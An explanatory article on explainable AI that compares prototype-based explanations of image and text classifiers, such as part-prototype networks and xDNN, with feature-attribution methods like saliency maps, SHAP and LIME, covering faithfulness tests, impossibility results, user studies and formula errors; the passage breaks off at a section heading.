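# Prototype-based and holistic explanations as an alternative to feature attribution

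## What do the two kinds of explanation tell a person?

Research in explainable artificial intelligence develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs by bird species or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label through long chains of arithmetic on learned numbers. Showing people all of this arithmetic would not help them, so an explanation has to pick out something they can understand.

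A *feature attribution* gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a table column) a score for its influence on one output. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a *saliency map*. A *prototype-based explanation* explains the model's label by the input's resemblance to known items, either as a whole or in its parts. A *prototype* is a representative item, or part of one, that the model compares with new inputs. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for image models, sums up this reasoning as "this object looks like that object" and describes it as very close to human thinking, a claim that needs evidence from psychology.

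### One woodpecker, three explanations

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish 200 bird species and showed step by step how it correctly labelled a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Suppose a birdwatcher asks why the network chose that label.

A saliency map would give the birdwatcher the same photograph with colours laid over it, warm where the pixels pushed the model towards "red-bellied woodpecker" and cool where they hardly mattered. From a warm patch on the head, the birdwatcher learns that the evidence lies there, but not whether it was the red crown, the length of the bill or something no birdwatcher would think of. Coarser maps may not even narrow the evidence down to the head because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they usually highlight the whole object.

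Three well-known methods compute such scores differently. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, which produces coarse grids showing where certain patterns occur. It weights each grid by how strongly the label's score responds to it, then adds the weighted grids into a heat map. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by hiding some regions, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights become the scores. SHAP scores each feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added to the possible combinations of the others.

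Instead of colours, the other kind of explanation shows the birdwatcher the three or four whole training images that the model places closest to the new photograph of a woodpecker. The birdwatcher learns what the new bird resembles. If all the neighbours are red-bellied woodpeckers, the label looks secure; if another species appears among them, the decision was probably close. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe this situation for handwritten digits in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. A 4 is often hard to tell from a 9, so they expect prototypes of both digits to appear for an uncertain 9. But the birdwatcher has to guess how the photographs are alike, which may be in the birds' plumage, their pose or just the kind of tree they cling to.

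The network of Chen and colleagues produces matched parts, so the numbers here are real. It matched a patch on the photographed bird's head to a stored patch from the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, with a score of 6.499, and a patch on the wing to a stored wing patch, with a score of 4.392. It weighted such scores and added them into a total for the species, and did the same for every other species. The birdwatcher learns which parts of the bird resemble which stored parts.

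A stored head or wing like this is a *prototypical part*. A *part-prototype model* is a classifier that bases its decision on how strongly the input matches such parts. A *whole-item prototype* is a complete image, text or recording used as a prototype.

The matched parts also come with a heat map, because the network marks where in the photograph it found each match. The warm area shows where the photograph resembles one particular prototype, whereas in a saliency map, which can look similar, it shows which pixels influenced the label. A patch can closely resemble a prototype and still add little to the total if the prototype has a small weight.

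The person looking at the explanation supplies the words "head" and "wing". The network trained on photographs labelled with species names, but nobody had marked the parts of the birds. It pairs one patch with another, and the person recognises two heads. A *semantic comparison* goes further than paired patches by describing the similarity in terms that are meaningful to people, such as "both birds have a barred back".

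The same contrast applies to text and tables. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) compares the types of explanation for images, text and tables. In one example, a model labels the sentence "the movie is not that bad" as positive. A feature attribution highlights each word according to its contribution, while the prototype is a typical positive phrase that contains "not bad". For a model that classifies people by income, the attribution gives a number for each attribute, and the prototype is a typical high earner, aged 35 to 60, with a college or master's degree.

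### Turning resemblance into a number

A computer needs a definition of "resembles", and pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor one. Shifting the woodpecker slightly to the left changes many pixels, though anyone would call it the same picture. Li and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods tend to perform poorly on raw pixels.

Networks therefore compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which they represent inputs. The digit network of Li and colleagues turns an image of 784 numbers (28 by 28 pixels) into a list of 40. Training makes these lists useful for telling the classes apart, and one part of the training objective pulls each training image's embedding towards a prototype.

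The *distance* between two embeddings is the ordinary geometric distance. Squaring the differences between corresponding numbers and adding them up gives the squared distance, and the square root of that is the distance itself. For example, (1, 2) and (1, 3) have a squared distance of 1, while (1, 2) and (3, 5) have a squared distance of 4 + 9 = 13. The first pair is therefore more alike in the network's representation.

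A *similarity score* rises as the distance falls. Chen and colleagues give a second example with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best-matching patch scored 3.954 against the stored head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the stored head of a Brewer's sparrow, so by the network's measure the first head was more strongly present. These scores are not percentages, and because the formula behind them is logarithmic, they don't mean that the first match is "nearly three times as alike". They do reliably rank the matches, but the ranking depends on the network's training. Two patches are close if training has put their embeddings close together, whether or not a birdwatcher would consider them alike.

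### Does the explanation come from the model or from outside it?

The head and wing scores of the woodpecker are a *built-in explanation*. The network adds them up to reach its answer, so displaying them shows steps of the decision. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced afterwards for a model that wasn't designed to give one, for example by running LIME on a finished bird classifier. Bodria and colleagues list both LIME and SHAP as post-hoc. Li and colleagues object to the post-hoc approach because it may be easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of one classification, none of them the correct reason.

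Prototypes and feature attributions can each be built into a model or produced post hoc. Li and colleagues mention a network that extracts part of its input as a rationale and then predicts from that part, so the highlighting is built into the model. Prototypes can also be added after training, since anyone with access to a network's embeddings can look up the nearest training images. Karolczak (2025) observes in lecture slides that built-in prototype methods often use parts or patches, while post-hoc ones often use entire instances. If a study finds prototypes better or worse than saliency maps, the result may therefore reflect both the form of the explanation and whether it was built in or post hoc.

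The origin matters because of *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation correctly reports what determined the model's output. How sensible an explanation looks is no evidence of its faithfulness. Suppose a classifier recognizes red-bellied woodpeckers by a garden feeder, because most of its training photographs of them happened to include one. An explanation that pairs the bird's head with another woodpecker's head would look sensible to a birdwatcher but be false, while a faithful explanation would point to the feeder and look absurd.

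Feature attributions can be checked directly. Bodria and colleagues describe a measure that removes the features an explanation ranks as important, one after another, and records how much the model's performance drops each time. It then correlates the claimed importance with these drops, on a scale from −1 to 1. The measure needs a score for every feature. An explanation made up of three similar photographs has no such scores and nothing obvious to remove, so prototypes have to be tested with other methods.

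Chen and colleagues defend their prototypes on the grounds that the network uses them in its computation. Images found afterwards, by searching for what excites an ordinary network's internal units, play no part in that network's computation and may misrepresent it. Chen and colleagues are right about the scores, since the 6.499 was part of the total. But this doesn't show that the network responded to whatever a person notices when looking at the two heads.

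### "Holistic", and some near relatives of the prototype

For prototypes, a *holistic explanation* compares items as wholes, without dividing the credit among their features. The row of similar woodpecker photographs is holistic in this sense, but the head and wing scores divide the credit among parts, much as a saliency map divides it among pixels, though the parts are far fewer and larger.

Some authors use "holistic" differently. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, calls an approach holistic when it combines several explanation methods with human interaction and suitable evaluation. In her examples from digital pathology, a doctor might ask for a heat map of a tissue sample, then for the rules behind the diagnosis, then for a typical sample to compare. This combination includes both prototypes and feature attributions.

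People also confuse prototypes with counterfactuals, because both put a second item next to the first. In a counterfactual, the second item has a different label. Bodria and colleagues turn "the movie is not that bad" into "the movie is that bad", and the label flips from positive to negative. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, describe a refused loan that the model would have granted to someone with a higher income. A counterfactual shows what would have to change, which an applicant who wants the loan may find more useful than a prototype of a typical refused application.

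A training image's influence on a prediction is different from its typicality or its similarity to the new photograph. Vadillo and colleagues mention influence functions, which estimate which training images are most responsible for a prediction, meaning roughly that the prediction would shift if the model had trained without them. A woodpecker photograph labeled as the wrong species could be highly influential without being typical of anything. A near-duplicate of the new photograph might have had little influence if the model could have learned the same thing from plenty of other images.

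Researchers use "prototype" in different ways. For Li and colleagues, it means something identical or very close to a real training item. Lancaster University's *eXplainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)* describes a network whose prototypes are selected data samples, which users can view directly. In few-shot learning, where a model learns a class from a handful of examples, the prototype is often the average of their embeddings. That average may not correspond to any picture a person could look at, and a prototype is useful in an explanation only if people can inspect it.

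### Where the idea came from

Explaining by comparison is older than deep learning. In *case-based reasoning*, a program solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing what it knows about it. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier, and who reuses that diagnosis. The example assumes that important symptoms prompted the memory, not the patient's hair colour. They trace the approach within AI to Roger Schank's work on memory (1982). They name Janet Kolodner's CYRUS (1983), which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, as perhaps the first case-based reasoning system. Statisticians worked on the related problem of choosing a few cases to represent a large collection. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection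 for interpretable classification*, started from 7,291 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They simplified the classifier by keeping a subset of the images, rather than the usual subset of the pixels. Their method draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate image and looks for a small set of balls that covers as many digits of the right class and as few of the wrong classes as possible. The images at the centres of these balls become the prototypes, and a new digit takes the class of the nearest one. The method picked many more 0s than 1s as prototypes, because people write 0 in more different ways.

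*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) also shows in what respect a case is typical. The model sorts unlabelled data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real, "quintessential" observation and the few features that matter for it. In a toy example with cartoon faces, the prototype of one cluster is a green square face, and the model marks only colour and shape as important. On a task that required understanding the clusters, participants did significantly better with this output than with that of an older clustering method. This model and the prototype method described before it relied on features fixed in advance or on distances that the user supplied. Li and colleagues (2018) built whole-item prototypes into a deep network, which learned them together with the embedding. A decoder, a component that turns an embedding back into an image, drew the prototypes, but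 according to Chen and colleagues it failed to produce realistic images when the training data were natural photographs. The part-prototype model of Chen and colleagues (2019) has no decoder. It ties each prototype to a patch of an actual training image, so the birdwatcher sees part of a real woodpecker.

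## What is missing from a map of important pixels or words?

Critics make three complaints about feature attribution. The first is that a pixel means nothing to a person, which is why the warm patch on the woodpecker's head left the birdwatcher guessing. The second is that additive scores can't show an effect that depends on a combination of features. The third is that the scores may not accurately reflect the model. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a map can be perfectly faithful to the model and still be hard to interpret.

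### A pixel has no meaning of its own

In a table, a feature usually has a meaning people know. If a loan model gives "income" a high score, the applicant knows what income is. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) points out that single pixels have no such meaning. People recognize patterns across many pixels, like a red crown, and a pattern falls on different pixels in every photograph. A person has to guess from the highlighted region which pattern the model responded to, and the map can't correct a wrong guess.

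In their example, a clinician uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans, and the maps highlight fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and may conclude that the model has learned to detect it. But a model that responded to some other property of the same region could produce the same map. Drawing that conclusion from the map is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence because it fits what one already believes, and it affects how far the clinician trusts the model with the next patient.

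A map can highlight the correct location and still be useless. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) studies models that score how well two images go together. In one example, the model matches a necklace with a ring, and the map highlights the necklace, which is the only object in its picture. A person needs to know that the two pieces share a colour, but the map can't show this because colour occupies the same pixels as shape and texture. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) notes that a map also can't highlight contrast or lighting, which can affect a label but belong to the image as a whole.

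Soria, Chihani and colleagues argue in *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* that the pixel is the wrong level of abstraction for the person receiving an explanation, and that prototypes or concepts suit people better. They do not test this on users.

### Adding up "not" and "bad"

Words have meanings, so the complaint about pixels mostly doesn't apply to text, but words also change each other's meaning. In the earlier review, "the movie is not that bad", the two words that matter are "not" and "bad". Suppose the model outputs 0 when neither word is present, −1 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and +1 for both, where positive numbers mean a favourable review.

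The score that SHAP gives a word is its Shapley value, an average over the orders in which the words can arrive. With two words there are only two:

| Order of arrival | Change due to "not" | Change due to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 |

The scores correctly add up to 1, the model's output for the full phrase. But "bad" receives 0, the score of a word with no effect, even though deleting it would change the output from +1 to −1 and flip the label. And "not" looks favourable, although by itself it counts against the film.

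On its own, "not" contributes −1 and "bad" contributes −2, for a sum of −3. The model's output for the two words together is +1, so the combination adds 4. The Shapley calculation divides this 4 equally between the words, giving "not" a score of −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" a score of −2 + 2 = 0. The scores would be the same for a different model in which "not" always adds 1 and "bad" always adds nothing.

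A separate score for the pair would restore the missing 4, but scoring combinations makes the explanation longer, since a review of 20 words has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A prototype such as "not bad" keeps the phrase whole, although it doesn't show how much each word contributed.

A feature can receive a score of 0 and still affect the output, as the "bad" in "not bad" does. Designers of attribution methods commonly require that a feature with no effect on the output receive a score of 0, a rule that *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) includes among the standard axioms, but the reverse doesn't follow. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a case of this mistaken inference outside toy examples. In an analysis of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility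 criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

So far we have assumed that the scores are accurate, though hard to interpret. They may not be accurate, and a simple test can catch the worst cases. If a map explains what a network has learned, then destroying what the network has learned should drastically change the map.

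In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers. They worked down from the output end in 17 steps until no learned weights remained, redrawing the maps as they went. Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel, changed substantially, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together.

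In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, but the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

These maps look convincing because they trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that they strikingly resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. They could also explain why for a single-layer network. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at an edge, so even a network with random weights produces a map showing the contours of a bird. A viewer who sees the outline then concludes that the network based its prediction on the bird.

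Integrated Gradients, another popular method, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the difference between the two images. After several rounds of randomisation, a person could still make out the bird, because the multiplication copies the picture into the map. But the plus and minus signs were scrambled, which someone judging by eye would have missed. When the comparison took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

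The verdict on Guided Backpropagation is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When pictures contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The objection is fair, because when a photograph contains little besides one bird, a method that draws outlines will highlight the bird whatever the network has learned. Newer networks can also pass the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

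Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule methods out, though. Passing them doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

### What the scores cannot tell about a small change

People usually consult an attribution to learn what would happen if the input were different. For example, a refused applicant might ask whether to raise or lower a figure on the form, or a hospital might ask whether a watermark on its X-rays affects the diagnosis. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of attribution methods can't be relied on to answer such questions.

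The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the whole training set. It is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite in their favour.

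Suppose a lender's model has one feature, the share of available credit that an applicant is using. The output is 0.5 at the baseline of 0% and 0.7 at the applicant's 30%. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, whatever the model does in between. The score is therefore the same whether the output is still rising at 30%, so the applicant should use more credit to raise it, or peaked at 20% and is now falling, so the applicant should use less.

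The proof extends this trick to many features. It holds the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the score takes any value one likes. A user who sees only the score therefore can't distinguish a model that is rising from one that is falling. In the language of statistical tests,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1,$$

where specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the default hypothesis (say, "rising") and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than the coin.

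The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as a black image does for nearly any photograph. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them the scores give the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they use no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients do work for small enough changes.

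A guarantee about the least favourable model might matter little if training rarely produced such models. So the team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and found the true answers by varying one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The table results are stronger evidence against these methods, because the image features were single pixels and hardly anyone reads a saliency map to find out about one pixel.

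Their remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model many times. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a real influence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. This takes a lot of computation, but it directly tests whether the feature influences the output.

When two features carry nearly the same information, as height in centimetres and height in inches do, equally accurate models can rely on either. A preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that no ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable from one model to the next. A proof-checking program has verified the argument. But some of the instability in rankings comes from the models, since a faithful explanation has to change when the model relies on a different feature.

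### Maps in front of people

An imperfect map could still help. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this by asking 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new images. For each new image, participants studied 12 similar training images and the network's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12 training images.

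The maps taught participants about some of the network's features but hardly helped them predict what it would do. When participants named features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. Their predictions were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Their confidence did not differ.

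Even 60.7% overstates how useful the maps were. By design, the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the study's 14 images, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses, and these errors are where an explanation would be most valuable. A map is little help with a miss, because it highlights evidence that is present and the network has failed to find any.

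Everyone in the study saw similar training images, so the study measured what maps add to examples. Some later experiments instead compare maps with examples.

Plummer and colleagues asked people to guess which of two images a similarity model had judged the better match for a third. On fashion photographs, people without any explanation were right 66.0% of the time. Those given saliency maps were right only 56.7% of the time, yet all of them said the maps had helped. Politeness alone doesn't explain this, since only 20% of those shown randomly generated maps called them helpful. On animal photographs, the maps did seem to improve accuracy, which rose from 42.0% to 53.8%, and 87.5% of people found them helpful.

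The study divided 59 people among seven versions, so each version had about eight people and eighty answers. A gap of nine or twelve points can easily arise by chance in samples that small, so it would be rash to conclude that maps worsen people's performance on clothes and improve it on animals. The fashion result does illustrate that users' approval is poor evidence that an explanation has informed them.

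### The case for keeping the maps

One advantage of feature attribution is convenience. SHAP and LIME only need to run a model on altered inputs, so they work on nearly any trained classifier and any kind of data without changes to the model. By contrast, three of the four prototype methods in Bodria and colleagues' table of methods for tabular data work only with a particular type of model. If a hospital has already bought its classifier, attribution may be the only kind of explanation available.

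Maps can also expose *shortcuts*, misleading cues like the garden feeder in the woodpecker photographs. In an experiment that Alqaraawi and colleagues summarise, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. Participants rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations. The location of the highlighted region was enough to reveal the shortcut, because snow isn't part of the animal. This was an easy case, with two classes and one obvious bias, and a shortcut inside the animal's outline would be much harder to spot.

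Cinà and colleagues worry about confirmation bias, but they think attributions are worth keeping if users stop judging them by eye. Instead, the user first writes down a precise hypothesis, such as "at least 30% of the total score falls on this object", and then checks it over many inputs. They applied this method to a network that decided, with 91.5% accuracy, whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in the picture. Only the red shape, the biggest shape and the smallest shape should matter, but together they tended to receive less than half of the total SHAP score. Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network was using some spurious cue.

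The result was similar with text. One question-answering model learned only from passages with the answer in the first sentence, and another learned from passages with answers spread throughout. The first sentence often received about half of the total score in the biased model, but typically only about a tenth in the other. This was a fairer test of the scores because the experimenters had planted the bias and knew what the scores should show.

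The procedure can also recover part of what a single set of scores does not show. In a table of artificial data, Cinà and colleagues made one feature count for or against an outcome depending on a second feature. No individual explanation shows that dependence, but the pattern of SHAP scores over many rows did. They acknowledge that all of this assumes the scores are reasonably faithful.

Some defenders of feature attribution accept the theorems and want heat maps to be better labelled. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), no attribution method is free of assumptions, so anyone who publishes a heat map should state the baseline and other choices behind it. Bilodeau and colleagues got different results when they ran Integrated Gradients with two different baselines. These choices should be stated even when two methods agree, because the agreement may come from their shared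 design. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows formally that methods built on the same standard axioms tend to produce similar scores.

The remaining defence of attributions is that they can be tested. A deletion test removes the top-ranked features and measures how far performance falls. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of claimed importance and records how quickly the model's score rises. Software can run both without a human judge, though images with parts deleted are unlike the training images, which may account for some of the fall. Plummer and colleagues ran both tests on four ways of making maps for their similarity models. RISE, which hides random sets of regions and averages the effects, did best in both tests on the fashion photographs, and it also produced the maps that accompanied the drop from 66.0% to 56.7%.

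## How can a model decide by comparing whole items?

Instead of explaining a finished network with a map, a designer can build a classifier whose last steps are comparisons with stored pictures, which a person can look at too. Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2025), in *IDEAL*, give a general form for such classifiers:

$$\hat{y} = h\big(d(x, p_1),\ d(x, p_2),\ \ldots,\ d(x, p_n)\big)$$

Here *x* is the new photograph, the *p*s are the prototypes and *ŷ* is the label. The function *d* measures how far the photograph is from one prototype, usually as the distance between their embeddings. The function *h* turns the list of distances into a label. The simplest *h* is *winner takes all*, which gives the photograph the label of its nearest prototype. Another is a vote among the few nearest prototypes. The part-prototype model of Chen and colleagues also fits this form, with a *d* based on the best-matching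 patch.

Here the prototypes stay in the formula, so adding or removing one can change the label, whereas an ordinary network uses its training images only to set the weights. But a person can follow only the second half of the calculation, because the function *d* usually contains a neural network. Angelov and colleagues acknowledge that prototype methods often use similarity measures that nobody can interpret.

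### How xDNN reaches a label

Lancaster University's xDNN compares whole images (Angelov and Soares, 2020, *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*). It runs each image through VGG-16, an image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, then takes 4,096 numbers from a late layer and rescales each to between 0 and 1. These numbers describe the whole image, with no separate set for parts such as a head or a wing.

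Training then handles each class separately. For every image in the class, xDNN computes a *density*,

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2},$$

where *μ* is the average embedding of the class and *σ*² is the variance, which measures how widely the embeddings scatter around that average. The density is 1 at the average and falls towards 0 far away from it.

xDNN processes the images one at a time and makes the first one a prototype. A later image becomes a prototype if no existing prototype has a higher density, or if none has a lower density. Otherwise it joins the nearest prototype, and xDNN averages its embedding into that prototype's vector. Angelov and Soares call a prototype and the images that join it a *data cloud*.

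The prototypes of a class form a rule: IF the photograph resembles prototype 1 OR prototype 2 OR prototype 3, THEN it shows a red-bellied woodpecker. Such rules can get long. In a test on lung scans, the rule for COVID-19 had 33 prototypes. xDNN shortens the rules by merging neighbouring clouds of the same class.

For a new photograph, xDNN computes its similarity to each prototype,

$$S(x, p) = \frac{1}{1 + d^2/\sigma^2},$$

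where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings. It takes the highest similarity within each class and then the highest across the classes. The label therefore comes from the single most similar prototype, however long the rule is.

### Adding one prototype

Suppose *σ*² is 0.5 and the model has three prototypes, two of red-bellied woodpeckers and one of a downy woodpecker. A new photograph arrives with these distances:

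| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker A | 0.2 | 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.71 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker B | 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| Downy woodpecker C | 1.0 | 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33 |

The model predicts "red-bellied woodpecker" because of A. Adding another downy woodpecker, D, at a squared distance of 0.1 changes the label to "downy woodpecker", because D's similarity is 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. The photograph, the embedding and the other three similarities stay the same.

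A different *h* would have kept the old label. The three nearest prototypes are now D, A and B, and the red-bellied woodpecker would win a vote among them two to one. So an explanation that lists similar pictures also has to include how the model combines them. Under winner-takes-all, B has no effect on the label, although someone who sees it beside A may well take it as supporting evidence.

The example uses the same *σ*² for every prototype, so the most similar prototype is the nearest one. If each prototype had its own *σ*², one with a widely scattered cloud could be more similar to the item than a nearer one with a tight cloud. In the preprint of the xDNN paper, Angelov and Soares (2019) give each prototype its own *σ* in the similarity formula, but *σ* has no index in the manuscript that the journal *Neural Networks* accepted in 2020.

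### Errors in the printed formulas

The similarity formula in the xDNN preprint contains an error that matters to anyone reimplementing the method. It uses *x* − *p* where it should use the squared distance. The difference between two embeddings is a list of numbers, so the formula doesn't produce a single similarity score. The accepted manuscript corrects this.

It doesn't correct the update of the prototype vector. If a cloud already has *n* images, the average after adding image *x* should be

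$$p \leftarrow \frac{n}{n+1}\,p + \frac{1}{n+1}\,x.$$

Both versions also give *x* the weight *n*/(*n* + 1). With four images in the cloud, both weights are 4/5, so they add up to 1.6 instead of 1. A fifth image identical to the first four should leave the average unchanged, but the printed formula makes it 60% larger. *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (Angelov and Soares, 2020) repeats these weights in a follow-up method that replaces winner takes all with a tree of pairwise comparisons.

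This is probably an error in the write-up, not the experiments. The xDNN manuscript uses the correct weights for the class average *μ*, and a model whose prototypes kept growing would be unlikely to classify well.

The accepted manuscript also has a second density formula, for updating as data arrive. Its denominator is 1 + *d*² + *σ*² instead of 1 + *d*²/*σ*², where *d* is the distance from the class average. The two formulas give different values, but both values fall as *d* grows, so they rank the images of a class identically. The choice of prototypes depends only on that ranking.

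### Does the model compare with the picture it shows?

Even with the right weights, averaging can leave a prototype's embedding out of step with its stored image. Angelov and Soares describe their prototypes as actual training images. This is true when xDNN creates a prototype, because it stores both the image and the image's embedding. When other images join the cloud, the update changes the embedding but not the stored image. The model then compares new photographs with the average of the cloud, while the rule still shows the first image in it.

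An example with embeddings of a single number shows the size of the effect. The stored picture is at 0, and images at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 join its cloud, which moves the vector to 0.45. For a new photograph at 0.5, the squared distance to the vector is 0.0025, and with *σ*² = 0.5 the similarity is 0.995. The squared distance to the picture itself is 0.25, which would give a similarity of only 0.67. The user would see the stored picture next to a score of 0.995, which is the photograph's similarity to the vector and not to the picture.

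Angelov and Soares don't report how far their prototypes drift, and in a tight cloud the drift may be small. A designer can also avoid it easily after training by going back to the embedding of the stored picture, or by replacing the picture with the training image nearest to the average.

Li and colleagues' 2018 digit network matches pictures to vectors in another way. It uses an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder produces the embeddings and a decoder draws the prototypes. The two train together, with a penalty for differences between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. Each prototype is a point in the embedding space that training can move, and the decoder always draws its picture from the same vector the model uses. Training also pulls each prototype towards a real training image, because the decoder might otherwise draw something that doesn't look like a digit. The method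 needs a good decoder, which is why it struggled with natural photographs.

### Prototypes that are far from typical

Angelov and Soares describe the prototypes as local peaks of the density, meaning typical members of their class. But the rule for admitting prototypes accepts an image whose density is at least as low as that of every existing prototype, which means the image is at least as far from the class average as any of them. A photograph that mostly shows a garden feeder, or one with the wrong species label, could become a prototype this way.

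The rule can also miss images that should have their own prototype. Suppose a class has one prototype close to its average and another far from it, and the photographs of juvenile birds lie at an intermediate distance in a different direction. Each juvenile photograph's density falls between those of the two prototypes, so the rule assigns it to the nearer one and never creates a prototype for juveniles, however many there are. The manuscript defines a radius of influence for each prototype that could have prevented this, but the printed rule doesn't use it.

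Keeping some unusual items as prototypes can help, because a winner-takes-all model recognises a rare plumage more easily when one of its prototypes shows it. But the user can't tell which prototypes are typical of the class and which are unusual.

MMD-critic, a method that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), separates prototypes from *criticisms*, the items that the prototypes represent badly. It chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset, measured by a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It then picks criticisms from the regions where the two distributions still differ most. For the red-bellied woodpecker, the prototypes might be adults on tree trunks and a criticism might be a bird in flight.

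### Real images or averages

Angelov and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses by using real images as prototypes. They divided the embeddings of each class into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that represents each cluster by its average. When the prototype is this average, the user can only look at the images in that cluster. The other version uses the real image nearest to each average as the prototype.

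The results below are for ViT-L, a large image network whose weights the researchers did not change when applying it to these datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy with averages (%) | Accuracy with real images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals, 10 classes) | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images, 100 classes) | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| STL-10 (objects and animals, 10 classes) | 99.7 | 99.6 |
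| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.1 | 93.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) | 88.9 | 84.0 |

Real images were less accurate as prototypes than averages on every dataset, by a fraction of a percentage point to almost five points. A vote among several prototypes can recover much of the lost accuracy. With a smaller network, ViT, on CIFAR-10, averages reached 95.59% and the single nearest real image reached 94.04%. A vote among the nine nearest real images reached 95.34%, but gives the user nine pictures to look at instead of one.

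### How much of the accuracy comes from the prototypes?

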